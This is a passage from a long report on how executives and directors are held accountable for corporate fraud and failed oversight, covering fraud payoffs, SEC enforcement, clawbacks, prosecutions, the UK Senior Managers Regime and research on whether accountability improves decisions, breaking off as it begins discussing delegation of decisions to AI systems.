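The losses were the fall in the value of those shares after the misconduct came out, any fines, and the pay a dismissed executive would have earned until age 65, minus earnings from a new job. Amiram and colleagues assumed that companies and insurers paid all settlements of investors' lawsuits, as they nearly always do.

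One of the 499 was Arthur Knapp, the finance chief of OCZ Technology, a computer storage maker. The SEC charged him with accounting fraud. Knapp gained about $4.6 million: $3.8 million from the rise in the shares he kept, $0.7 million from trading and $0.1 million from incentive pay. Discovery then cost him about $7.6 million: $7.1 million on the shares, $0.4 million in lost pay and only $0.13 million in payments to the SEC. These figures imply a net loss of about $3.0 million, although the paper reports $3.6 million.

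| Group | People | Average gain | Average loss | Came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC alleged fraud | 37 | $5.3 million | $20.0 million | 1 (2.7%) |
| Investors sued | 253 | $13.4 million | $38.5 million | 61 (24.1%) |
| Company restated its accounts | 209 | $6.9 million | $13.5 million | 67 (32.1%) |
| All | 499 | $10.1 million | $26.7 million | 129 (25.9%) |

The averages are high because of a few very rich executives. The median gain was $0.9 million and the median loss $4.4 million.

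The two papers agree about people whom the SEC accuses. Only one of the 37 accused executives came out ahead, even though Amiram and colleagues left out nine people who were also under criminal investigation. They left these people out because they could not estimate the financial cost of prison. The papers seem to disagree because the other 462 of the 499 executives had faced no official accusation. Of those who came out ahead, 93 per cent had kept their jobs.

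Some of these executives may have done nothing wrong. Judges had dismissed nearly half of the investors' suits, and excluding those lowers the share who came out ahead in that group from 24.1 to 14.0 per cent. In the restatement group, the researchers assumed that the chief executive and the finance chief were to blame. A chief executive who kept the job because a subordinate had made an innocent error would look like a wrongdoer who went unpunished.

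The method also counts gains on shares that the executive never sold, which can overstate the benefit of fraud. Suppose an executive's shares rise from $10 to $20 while the accounts are false, then fall to $12 when the truth comes out. The method records a gain of $10 and a loss of $8 a share, so the executive is $2 ahead, even if that $2 reflects a good product. When gains on unsold shares are excluded, 14.2 per cent of the 499 came out ahead, and nobody in the SEC group did. The estimate of lost pay, however, is too high, because few executives would have kept the same job until 65.

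The papers also measure job losses differently. Amiram and colleagues counted an executive as dismissed only if the departure looked forced and came between one year before and two years after the discovery. By this test, 39 per cent were dismissed, still far more than the roughly 9 per cent whom boards would normally force out in three years. Of those dismissed, 64 per cent found new work, usually at small private companies.

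### How much fraud comes to light

Both papers cover only discovered misconduct, but a person deciding whether to falsify accounts would also consider the chance of not being caught. Misconduct pays on average when the probability of discovery is less than the gain divided by the loss on discovery. For Knapp, that ratio is about 0.6, so he would have expected to gain from the fraud if he had thought the chance of discovery was below about 60 per cent.

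Amiram and colleagues applied this test to all 499 executives. If fraud has a 25 per cent chance of being discovered, a little over half of them would have expected to gain from it. The share rises to 78 per cent if the chance is 5 per cent, and is still 28 per cent if the chance is 95 per cent. The often-repeated finding that fraud pays for most executives depends on assuming a 25 per cent chance, an estimate by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. The test also leaves out disgrace and the fear of prison, which may deter many people more than losing money does.

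Dyck, Morse and Zingales based their estimate of how much corporate fraud is detected on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the Enron scandal. All of Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the books closely. As a hypothetical example, suppose that fraud came to light at 3 per cent of other companies in this period and at 9 per cent of Andersen's former clients. If both groups committed fraud at the same rate, ordinary scrutiny was finding at most a third of it, because the new auditors presumably missed some too. In the version of the paper published in 2023, the economists estimated that about a third of fraud is detected and that a tenth of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

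The weak point is the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. The economists tested this assumption and found little difference beforehand, but Andersen's reputation makes some doubt reasonable.

A rough calculation shows how much the detection rate matters. Suppose 100 managers falsify accounts and a third of the cases are detected. If regulators acted on all of those cases, and the rates Karpoff and colleagues found held, about 31 of the 100 would lose their jobs and 9 would face criminal charges. The true numbers must be lower, since regulators pursue only some of the frauds that are detected.

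### Outside directors after a scandal

Outside directors rarely commit the fraud, and their usual fault is failed oversight. They almost never pay anything, so their main risk is to their reputation. That matters because many of them sit on several boards, and a seat at a large American company pays roughly $300,000 a year.

Suraj Srinivasan studied 409 companies that restated their earnings between 1997 and 2001. Within three years, 48 per cent of outside directors had left the companies that had overstated their profits, compared with 33 per cent at companies that had performed equally badly but had not restated. The restatement therefore seems to account for about 15 points. Directors on the audit committee, which supervises the accounts, were especially likely to leave after a serious overstatement. Directors also lost seats on other companies' boards, but they faced little penalty from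 the SEC or lawsuits.

In a 2007 study, Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani examined companies whose shareholders had sued for fraud. Outside directors did not leave these companies' boards at an unusual rate, but they held significantly fewer seats on other boards afterwards. They lost more seats when the fraud was worse and when they had been more responsible for preventing it. Companies with stronger governance were more likely to drop these directors, and the share prices of companies that dropped them tended to rise.

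Shareholders also distinguish between directors. In a 2014 article on securities class actions from 1996 to 2010, François Brochet and Srinivasan found that investors named only about 11 per cent of the independent directors as defendants. They tended to name members of the audit committee and directors who had sold shares while the price was inflated. The named directors later received more votes against re-election and were more likely to leave.

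By contrast, the economist Eric Helland found in 2006 little sign that fraud suits damaged the reputations of directors at the companies sued, and these directors tended to hold more board seats afterwards. The exception was the suits with the largest settlements. Helland's data probably included many weak suits, whereas a company that restates its profits has admitted an error. Other boards apparently ignore an accusation of fraud unless they have good reason to believe it. The evidence for career penalties is therefore fairly strong for serious failures, though none of these researchers could tell whether directors who gave up seats had wanted to keep them.

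### Fines and bars from office

The SEC can obtain fines, the return of illegal profits, and bars on running listed companies, but it cannot send anyone to prison. Its settlements normally forbid individuals from having an employer or insurer reimburse a fine, so an SEC fine is one of the few payments executives make with their own money. A bar may last for some years or for life, but the person may still run a private company.

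In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the SEC obtained bars against 119 people, down from 124 in 2024 and 133 in 2023. Many of them had probably never run a large company. The cases the SEC (2026) highlighted for that year include several Ponzi schemes, in which organisers pay old investors with new investors' money. The agency also closed 1,095 investigations without bringing a case.

Enforcement has since become rarer. The SEC (2026) filed 348 actions in fiscal 2026, compared with 456 in 2025 and 583 in 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The 2025 total was already the lowest in at least twenty years (Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen, 2026). Actions against listed companies have fallen even faster. Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, reports a count by Cornerstone Research and New York University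 of only 16 actions against listed companies and their subsidiaries in 2026, down from 56 the year before. The previous low since records began in 2010 was 37. Only 63 per cent of the defendants who settled had to pay anything, and none admitted guilt.

The SEC's current leaders say they no longer measure success by the number of cases. They want to concentrate on fraud and on individuals, and point out that fraud cases can take two years or more to build. If they are right, the number of cases should recover by about 2028. A larger share of the 16 actions named individuals than in any of the previous ten years. Across all the SEC's standalone actions, however, the share that charged at least one person was about two thirds in both 2025 and 2026. Because the total fell from 303 to 235, the number of actions that charged a person fell by more than a fifth, from about 202 to about 157.

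### Recovering executives' pay

American law has two ways to make executives return pay they received because the accounts were wrong. Neither requires proof that the executive did anything wrong, so, unlike a fraud case, they can be used against an honest manager.

The older one is section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. If a company has to restate its accounts because of misconduct by anyone, the chief executive and finance chief must give back their bonuses, share awards and profits from selling the company's shares for the twelve months after the false figures appeared. Only the SEC can enforce this. In the first settlement, in 2007, the chairman of the insurer UnitedHealth returned about $600 million in cash and options (Posner, *SEC files SOX 304 clawback case*). The case concerned the backdating of share options to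 make them more valuable.

For years the SEC used section 304 only against people whom it also accused of wrongdoing. In 2009 it sued a former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto without accusing him of any, and in 2011 he agreed to return $2.8 million, according to Cooley's *SEC Obtains $2.8 Million Faultless Clawback from CEO Under Sarbanes-Oxley Section 304*. Such cases remained unusual. CorpWatch's *Clawbacks Without Claws*, written at about that time, counts 31 executives at 20 companies since the law passed, and quotes an accounting analyst who called section 304 "a dormant enforcement tool". In 2022 SEC officials said that they were using the section more, and the lawyer Porter (2022) described the government's interest in recovering pay as "at a fever pitch". It is hard to say how long that lasted, because the SEC does not regularly publish a count of section 304 cases.

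Congress ordered a broader rule in 2010, but the stock exchanges did not put it into effect until 2023. It requires every listed company to recover excess incentive pay from current and former executives after a restatement, even one caused by an innocent mistake (National Law Review, *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule*, 2026). The rule covers the three years before the restatement, and the company may not insure or indemnify the executive against the loss.

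Suppose a chief executive received a bonus of $2 million because the company reported a profit of $220 million, and the correct profit of $200 million would have earned a bonus of $1.4 million. The company must recover $600,000, even though the executive has already paid tax on it. If the bonus had depended on customer numbers, the company would recover nothing.

The sums recovered have been small. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (Ervine, August 2026) summarises a survey by the pay consultant Mark Borges. Of 118 companies that had reported on whether they needed to recover pay, 19 said they did. Together they had recovered $9.8 million, less than a sixtieth of what one man returned in the UnitedHealth case, and the median was $193,000. One company waived repayment because it could not find its former executives. *Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026) cites the researcher Olga Usvyatsky's figures for the first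 half of 2026, when 142 companies reported correcting an error in their accounts, 57 checked whether executives owed money, and four disclosed a recovery.

The department store Macy's misclassified more than $150 million of delivery expenses over three years. In April 2025 it took back $600,000 of executives' bonuses, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting, not executive pay* (2025). Macy's had said that a single employee hid the expenses, so by its account the executives lost money for a failure they had not caused. No court had to decide whether they should have noticed it.

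### Prosecutions and the bankers of 2008

Of the penalties human executives face, prison seems the least like anything a machine could face. American prosecutors have shown that they can use it against senior people. A federal task force set up in 2002, after Enron, reported 1,236 corporate fraud convictions in its first five years, including those of 214 chief executives and presidents. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive of WorldCom, received a 25-year sentence.

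More than 800 bank officials went to prison after hundreds of American savings banks failed in the 1980s, the journalists Gretchen Morgenson and Louise Story reported in 2011. After the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, no chief executive of a large American bank faced criminal charges. The only executive of a major Wall Street bank to go to prison was Kareem Serageldin of Credit Suisse, who received 30 months for hiding losses on mortgage bonds. Some people at smaller firms received long sentences, including Lee Farkas, the chairman of a Florida mortgage lender, who got 30 years.

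The small number of prosecutions has several plausible explanations. Much of what the banks did, such as buying too many mortgage bonds, was bad judgment and not a crime. Intent is also hard to prove when lawyers and accountants have approved each step. In 2009 a jury acquitted two fund managers at the investment bank Bear Stearns of misleading their investors, which presumably discouraged other prosecutors. The federal judge Jed Rakoff was not persuaded. In a 2014 essay, he argued that the law lets a jury infer intent from deliberate blindness, and that the government had moved investigators to terrorism cases and grown used to settling with companies.

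Iceland provides some support for Rakoff's view. Its government appointed a special prosecutor, who won convictions against more than two dozen bankers, including the chief executive of Kaupthing, the country's largest bank. However, Iceland's banks had manipulated their own share prices, so the prosecutor may have had better evidence.

The American bankers did lose money when their shares collapsed. But Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in 2010 that the top five executives at Bear Stearns had received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and the top five at Lehman Brothers, which also failed, about $1 billion. Angelo Mozilo, the former head of the mortgage lender Countrywide, settled an SEC fraud case in 2010 for $67.5 million. Countrywide had promised to indemnify him, so others paid much of this, but he had to pay the $22.5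 million fine himself.

Prosecutors often agree to drop charges against a company if it makes a payment and keeps its promises to reform. The law professor Brandon Garrett examined about 300 such agreements from 2001 to 2014 and found that prosecutors had charged individual employees or officers in only about a third of the cases. Most of those charged were middle managers. A company can agree to pay a large sum, at its shareholders' expense, without anyone finding out who made the decision.

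White-collar prosecutions have become rarer. Researchers at Syracuse University, who collect federal court records, counted more than 10,000 white-collar defendants in 2011 and fewer than 5,000 in 2021. Most of these defendants were not executives, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often executives are prosecuted. In February 2025 the White House paused enforcement of the law against bribing foreign officials, and Randall notes that the SEC brought no bribery case against a listed company in fiscal 2026. A month after the pause, the president pardoned Trevor Milton, the founder of the truck maker Nikola. A jury had convicted Milton of lying to investors, but he had not yet begun his four-year sentence.

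Some executives still receive long prison sentences. Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, was sentenced to more than eleven years in 2022, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was sentenced to 25 years in 2024. Both had deceived investors about basic facts, which is much easier to explain to a jury than the valuation of a mortgage bond.

### The British Senior Managers Regime

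Britain also punished very few bankers after 2008. Regulators fined one executive, Peter Cummings, over the collapse of the bank HBOS, and in 2022 they ended a long investigation of its other former leaders without taking action. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The government responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. It attacks the problem of many hands directly:

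1. A regulator must approve each person who takes a senior job.
2. The firm must give the regulator a written statement of what that person is responsible for.
3. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, provided it can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

Managers therefore cannot easily argue that the failure was somebody else's job. They are still not liable for every bad result, because having taken reasonable steps is a complete defence. Parliament also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to take a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail, but prosecutors do not seem to have used this offence.

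Few cases have ended in a penalty. Two that did concerned the personal conduct of Jes Staley. In 2018 the regulators fined Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and he kept the job. In 2023 they fined him again and banned him from senior posts for misleading them about his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but reduced the fine to £1.1 million.

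The case of Carlos Abarca comes closer to what the regime's designers wanted. Abarca was the chief information officer of the bank TSB, which moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018 and locked up to 1.9 million people out of them. In 2023 a regulator fined Abarca £81,620 for relying on a supplier's assurance that it was ready without checking properly. TSB paid £48.65 million in fines.

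A small number of cases may mean that managers have become more careful or that regulators find the cases hard to prove, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes intended to halve the regime's administrative burden. They would require advance approval for fewer posts and take the rules on less senior staff out of legislation. Senior managers would remain personally responsible.

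### Wells Fargo and the Post Office

Wells Fargo set its branch staff such high sales targets that they opened up to 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank fired about 5,300 employees over five years, mostly junior ones, before the scandal became public in September 2016. The chief executive, John Stumpf, resigned a month later. The board made Stumpf give up about $69 million in pay, and a banking regulator later fined him $17.5 million and banned him from the industry for life, but he reportedly still left with more than $100 million. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, gave up about $67 million, paid the regulator $17 million and pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. Prosecutors asked for a year in prison, but the judge gave her three years' probation. The bank paid $3 billion in 2020 to settle criminal and civil investigations. Compared with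 other cases, Stumpf's penalties were unusually harsh for what was mainly failed oversight.

In Britain's Post Office scandal, the people who suffered most were those a computer system had wrongly implicated. The Post Office, which the government owns, relies on self-employed subpostmasters to run most of its branches. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that sometimes showed money missing when none was. The Post Office insisted that the system was reliable and demanded the money from them. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting, about 700 of them in cases the Post Office brought itself. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the accused had little access to such evidence. Some went to prison, many lost homes or savings, and a public inquiry reported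 in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves. A judge confirmed the system's faults in 2019, and Parliament cancelled the remaining convictions in 2024. Paula Vennells, the chief executive from 2012 to 2019, had earned several million pounds. She gave up directorships at two retailers and lost a royal honour. By the end of 2025 taxpayers had paid more than £1 billion in compensation. Police were still investigating, and no executive of the Post Office or Fujitsu had faced a criminal charge.

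## Whether accountability improves decisions

Having to answer for a decision can improve it, but boardrooms rarely meet the conditions in which psychologists have found this effect. The accountability objection to AI decision-makers relies on it. If consequences don't make executives decide better, a company loses less than it seems to by handing their decisions to AI.

Psychologists run experiments that compare participants who are told they will have to justify their judgments with participants who will not have to. These experiments show cause and effect fairly clearly, but mostly with students and small stakes. Economists study real executives, using company records to compare companies whose leaders became harder to sue, or carried more insurance, with companies whose leaders did not. It is much harder to tell what caused what in these studies.

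### When having to justify a decision helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments of the previous decades. They concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically only when several conditions hold together:

- people learn that they will have to justify themselves before they have formed an opinion;
- they do not know what their audience thinks;
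- the audience wants an accurate answer, and cares more about how they reached it than about a particular result;
- the audience is reasonably well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask.

Without these conditions, people have easier ways to cope. Someone who knows the audience's opinion can adopt it, and someone who has already committed to a choice tends to look for arguments to support it. A person who is still undecided and can't guess what will please the audience has to find the weak points in their own argument before anyone else does. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said, "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

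Other reviews report mixed effects. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and reports many desirable effects. Hall (2015) also lists harmful ones, including wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. Most participants in this literature were students, but professionals can benefit too. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, reports an experiment in which professional regulators judged a case from conflicting information. Accountability improved their recall and stopped them from giving too much weight to whatever they had read last.

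A chief executive who proposes an acquisition to the board meets few of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. The chief executive usually knows the directors well, has probably committed to the deal before presenting it, and expects the board to judge it by its results. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in a similar setting, in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

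### Persisting with a failing project

Executives often have to decide whether to put more money into a project that is going badly. In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw found that people invested more after bad news if they had chosen the project themselves. Researchers call this escalation of commitment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found only partial support for Staw's result.

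Simonson and Staw's *Deescalation Strategies* (1992) tested ways to prevent escalation. Students playing managers chose where to invest, learned that their choice was doing badly and then decided how much more to spend on it. Some expected to be evaluated on how they made the decision (process accountability), and others on how well their original investment turned out (outcome accountability). The students who answered for their process put less money into the failing choice. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, add that outcome accountability made students invest more. The likely reason is that stopping a project means admitting that it was a mistake, and continuing it delays that admission.

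Researchers later repeated the experiment with materials and a procedure as close to the original as possible, and found no effect of either kind of accountability. They also found no effect when they used a stronger manipulation and more participants. If the original finding were firmly established, it would count against much of what boards do, because dismissing a chief executive for poor results is a form of outcome accountability.

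Moser, Wolff and Soucek obtained a more favourable result with a different task in *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*. They asked 93 students to mentor a trainee who kept getting poor reports, and gave them eight chances to dismiss or transfer the trainee. Some expected to explain their decision process to a committee of experts, which made them more willing to give up on the trainee, mainly in the later stages. But only 76 students in three groups remained after exclusions, which is too few to be conclusive.

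Other remedies don't rely on accountability. Pala and colleagues describe experiments on failing new products in which better information did not help, because managers interpreted it to suit themselves. Fixing a stopping rule in advance worked better, as did separating the decision to continue from the original decision to invest.

### Process against outcome accountability

In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared process accountability with outcome accountability. Student participants estimated other people's attitudes and stated how likely each estimate was to be right. Those with process accountability expected an interview about their method, while those with outcome accountability could earn a bonus for accuracy. Process accountability produced better-calibrated estimates, meaning that the probabilities people gave came closer to how often they were right. Siegel-Jacobs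 and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, since it adds pressure without advice on what to do. But process accountability also led people to take more irrelevant information into account.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that such results carry over to organisations. Participants can infer from an interview that the researchers value their reasoning, which a bonus may not convey, so the interview could help for reasons unrelated to process. The participants also did not know which methods the interviewer would approve of, whereas employees usually do, because their organisation has rules and customary procedures. Patil and colleagues suspect that process accountability in organisations encourages people to follow the accepted procedure even when it is bad.

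Whether accountability helps also depends on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that process accountability helped in simple tasks, where people could weigh each piece of information separately, but not in tasks where the meaning of one piece depended on the others. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, found no benefit from process accountability.

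American company law relies mostly on process accountability. A court applying the business judgment rule asks whether the directors informed themselves, and hardly ever whether they chose well. But directors know the judge will look for several meetings, full minutes and a valuation from a bank. Patil and colleagues expect this kind of process accountability to produce conformity.

### A ten-month forecasting tournament

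The best evidence that outcome accountability can help comes from *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), a study of 1,850 volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency. Most of the volunteers were men, and nearly all were graduates. Between August 2014 and June 2015 they could forecast the answers to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date.

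Everyone in the main experiment received the same 90 minutes of training. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned each forecaster to one of three conditions. Some were accountable only for accuracy and received a score after each question closed. Others were accountable only for their process and received a monthly score. Half of each person's monthly score was based on habits associated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half on other forecasters' ratings of the person's written reasoning. For a hybrid group, accuracy and process counted equally.

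They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened. If a forecaster gives a 75 per cent chance to an event that then occurs, the errors are 0.25 for "yes" and 0.25 for "no", so the score is 0.0625 + 0.0625, or 0.125. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5. The table gives the scores for each group's averaged forecasts. The last column shows the probability a forecaster would have to assign to the correct answer on every yes-or-no question to get the same score.

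| Forecasters answered for | Brier score | Equivalent probability for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 63% |
| Accuracy and process | 0.30 | 61% |
| Process | 0.33 | 59% |
| Nothing | 0.41 | 55% |

The difference between accuracy and process accountability was smaller for individual forecasters, at about 0.02. The two groups did about equally well on early questions, but those accountable for accuracy did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues think these forecasters were freer to experiment, and so learned things that the guidelines did not cover.

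The comparison with forecasters who were not held accountable is much weaker. Chang and colleagues recruited that group separately, through press coverage, rather than assigning people to it at random from the main pool. The group also received no feedback. People who learn how their forecasts turned out can correct themselves even if nobody judges them, so much of the improvement may have come from feedback rather than accountability.

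Process accountability did clearly help other people. Independent forecasters read the participants' explanations and could then revise their own forecasts. They revised them after 10.6 per cent of readings when the writer was accountable for process, and after 8.2 per cent when the writer was accountable only for accuracy. In every group, about 85 per cent of these revisions made the reader's forecast more accurate.

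A forecaster could learn from more than a hundred clear results in ten months, whereas a chief executive may make two or three large acquisitions in a career and wait years to find out whether each one worked. Even then, people may disagree about the answer, as with Hewlett-Packard and Compaq. The experiment supports giving decision-makers frequent, accurate feedback, but because the forecasters faced nothing worse than a poor score and a low ranking, it provides no evidence that the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit would help.

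### State laws that made derivative suits harder

The ideal test of whether lawsuits improve management would make randomly chosen companies easier to sue. The closest thing to this in the United States is the adoption of universal demand laws by 23 states, not including Delaware, between 1989 and 2005. Before these laws, shareholders could sue on a company's behalf without first asking its board to sue if they showed that asking would be futile. The laws removed that exception, and boards nearly always refuse such requests.

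Economists compare how companies changed after their state adopted the rule with how other companies changed over the same period. Suppose companies in a state with the new rule went from 10 patents a year to 14, while similar companies elsewhere went from 10 to 12. Economists would credit the rule with two extra patents a year, because the other companies show roughly what would have happened without it.

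The finance scholar Ian Appel used this method and found that companies protected by the laws adopted more provisions that shield managers from takeovers and shareholder votes. This suggests that the threat of derivative suits had been restraining managers. Chen Lin, Sibo Liu and Gustavo Manso studied the same laws and found that protected companies spent more on research, moved into new areas of technology, and produced both more very influential patents and more patents that nobody cited. This is what one would expect if the threat of lawsuits had made managers too cautious.

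Both findings could be true, because managers who are harder to sue may entrench themselves and also take more worthwhile risks. But both depend on the laws having reduced lawsuits, and researchers disagree about whether they did. Appel reported a fall in derivative suits. In 2022 Dain Donelson and three colleagues found little sign that the laws had changed how often companies were sued. If they are right, something else must explain the differences in governance and patents.

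The method has other problems. Companies choose where to incorporate, and most large ones choose Delaware, so the companies under the new laws were not typical. Some states may also have changed other parts of their company law at about the same time. Many researchers have tested these 23 changes against a wide range of outcomes, from patents to accounting quality, so some of their findings are probably due to chance.

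Nevada provides a separate test because it sharply reduced the personal liability of directors and officers in 2001. Donelson and Christopher Yust found that the value and profitability of Nevada companies then fell relative to similar companies elsewhere. However, the law professor Ofer Eldar later found that Nevada's law probably benefited small companies with few institutional investors. Nevada attracts unusual companies, so either result may reflect the companies more than the law.

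### Insurance and the 2022 change for officers

Insurance reduces a lawsuit's effect on the person sued, so it could make executives careless. Chen Lin, Micah Officer and Hong Zou tested this in 2011 with Canadian companies, which, unlike American companies generally, disclose how much directors' and officers' insurance they carry. When a company with a lot of insurance announced an acquisition, its share price did worse on average than a less insured buyer's. The heavily insured buyers also tended to pay higher acquisition premiums, and the companies they bought seemed to fit less well with their own.

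This is consistent with the idea that insurance encourages bad deals, but managers who like risk may also buy more insurance. The researchers tried to correct for this statistically, but nobody can measure a manager's appetite for risk directly. It is also unclear how insurance would encourage bad deals, since Canadian outside directors almost never pay anything themselves anyway. The amount of insurance may well be a sign of reckless management rather than a cause.

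Delaware's 2022 amendment, which let companies exculpate their officers, might eventually provide a better test. Early research has mostly examined which companies adopted an exculpation clause. Jens Frankenreiter and Eric Talley found that far fewer companies initially adopted one than might have been expected. Because adoption is voluntary, comparisons between adopters and other companies will be weak evidence. The clause also leaves officers exposed to derivative suits, so even a careful study may find little change in how they make decisions.

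### Caution, paperwork and early departures

Accountability can also make decisions worse by making people too cautious. Courts cite this risk as a reason for leaving business decisions alone, and the patent findings are some evidence for it. Outside directors are especially prone to excess caution because most own few shares in the company.

Directors may also spend time on records that will protect them. After Smith v. Van Gorkom, American boards began routinely paying investment banks for a letter stating that the price of a merger was fair. Directors can show the letter to a judge, but the bank often earns most of its fee only if the deal goes through. Boeing's board kept much better records after its first oversight suit, and those records helped it defeat the second. A record may still reflect real attention, and some directors probably think harder because they know that someone will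 read the minutes.

Directors who sense trouble can also protect themselves by leaving early, because a scandal mostly damages the careers of those still on the board when it breaks. In *The Dark Side of Outside Directors*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2010) found that after outside directors left unexpectedly, their companies had worse profits and share returns, made worse acquisitions, and were more likely to restate their accounts or face a class action for fraud. The companies' share prices also fell when the news became public, so investors seem to have taken the departures as a warning.

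The study does not establish what the directors knew. Some may have left after losing an argument with the chief executive, and the companies may have done worse partly because they had lost a good director. American companies must disclose when a director resigns over a disagreement, but a director who wants to avoid a dispute can give another reason. Still, the pattern is a worrying sign for relying on reputation to discipline directors, because the risk to their reputation gives them a reason to leave just when the company most needs them.

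### Whether directors should face more liability

Black and colleagues are the best-known defenders of the present arrangement, in which outside directors who fail at oversight almost never pay. They do not claim that the legal rules are well designed. They point out that a director can lose money for mere carelessness in a perfect storm such as WorldCom's collapse, but lose nothing for much worse conduct elsewhere. That makes the rules a poor way to encourage careful oversight.

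Black and colleagues argue that pressures other than liability give directors most of their motivation to do their jobs well, and that more liability would do more harm than good. Directors want to keep their reputations and their seats on other boards, and they dislike being sued even when someone else pays. Black and colleagues cite research from 1990 showing that directors of bankrupt companies held significantly fewer board seats afterwards. They would prefer directors to own more shares, since shares also reward them for success.

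Black and colleagues see several drawbacks to raising liability. Besides more caution and paperwork, they expect fewer good candidates, especially rich ones, who have the most to lose. Higher fees could attract some of them back, but a director who depends on the fee may be reluctant to challenge the chief executive or resign in protest. They want directors who can afford to resign. Fahlenbrach and colleagues' findings complicate this, because a resignation that looks like independence may be an attempt to escape trouble at the company.

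The economist Achim Wambach objected that the absence of payments might show that the law is working. A town where nobody pays speeding fines may have no speeding. Black and colleagues replied that the threat of liability is too patchy to have this effect, so the good behaviour must have another cause.

They also argue that near-zero liability must be sensible because it has lasted for decades in many countries. When a Japanese court ordered managers of Daiwa Bank to pay $775 million, the parties settled for $2 million during the appeal, and Japan's legislature soon let companies limit an outside director's liability to twice the director's yearly pay. The argument from longevity is the weakest part of their case, because directors and managers are well organised and have good access to legislators, so a rule that protects them could last whether or not it benefits anyone else.

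The law professor Lisa Fairfax made the opposite case in the 2005 article *Spare the Rod, Spoil the Director?* Fairfax argued that reputation, social norms and markets are too weak to replace legal liability, and that directors take their duties less seriously when the law does not penalize neglect. The Enron and WorldCom scandals happened while all those pressures were in place. Fairfax also thought that people exaggerate the risk of good directors refusing to serve. Black and colleagues themselves accept that many directors would stay for the fees, prestige and contacts.

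The disagreement is largely about how well concern for reputation disciplines directors. The evidence on directors' careers suggests that other boards punish serious, proven failures but mostly ignore unproven accusations. That supports Black and colleagues on disasters that become public, and Fairfax on ordinary inattention that nobody notices. A moderate penalty might meet many of the objections to unlimited liability. For example, a director who earns $300,000 a year could have to pay up to $600,000 for consciously ignoring warnings. This would hurt most directors without ruining them, but only if the law stopped insurers from paying it. Nobody has tried this widely enough to show whether directors would monitor their companies more closely or only keep more detailed minutes.

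### Which purposes the evidence supports

Of the five purposes of accountability, obtaining an explanation has the clearest support. Forecasters who had to justify their reasoning wrote explanations that other people found more useful, even without the threat of a penalty.

The evidence for deterrence is weaker. Answering for results can make judgments more accurate when feedback is quick and frequent, but executives rarely get such feedback. The company studies have conflicting findings on whether the threat of lawsuits improves management, and they suggest that the threat may discourage good risks along with bad ones. These studies mostly concern honest decisions and oversight, so they provide little evidence on whether fear of prison deters fraud.

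There is some indirect support for removing a decision-maker. If people do persist with projects they chose themselves, a successor who did not choose the project will find it easier to stop it. Replacing the person would have this benefit even if the dismissal did not deter anyone.

Compensation and blame can be worthwhile even if they do not improve decisions. Paying investors back is worthwhile whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour, and victims may want a public judgment for its own sake. But there is little evidence that blaming executives leads to better decisions, so an argument that they should make decisions because they can be blamed has to rest on the value of blame itself.

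## What delegation to a machine does to blame and honesty

When a company hands a decision to an AI system, people still choose the system, set its goals and decide whether to keep using it. Experiments suggest that these people cheat more readily than when they act themselves. They may also escape some of the blame when the decision harms someone, though the evidence for this is mixed. Most of the research consists of laboratory games with small stakes and surveys of what managers expect to happen.

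### Passing an unfair choice to someone else

People can shift blame by delegating even when no machine is involved. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, gave groups of four students in Zurich 20 points to share, each worth three Swiss francs. The game had three steps:

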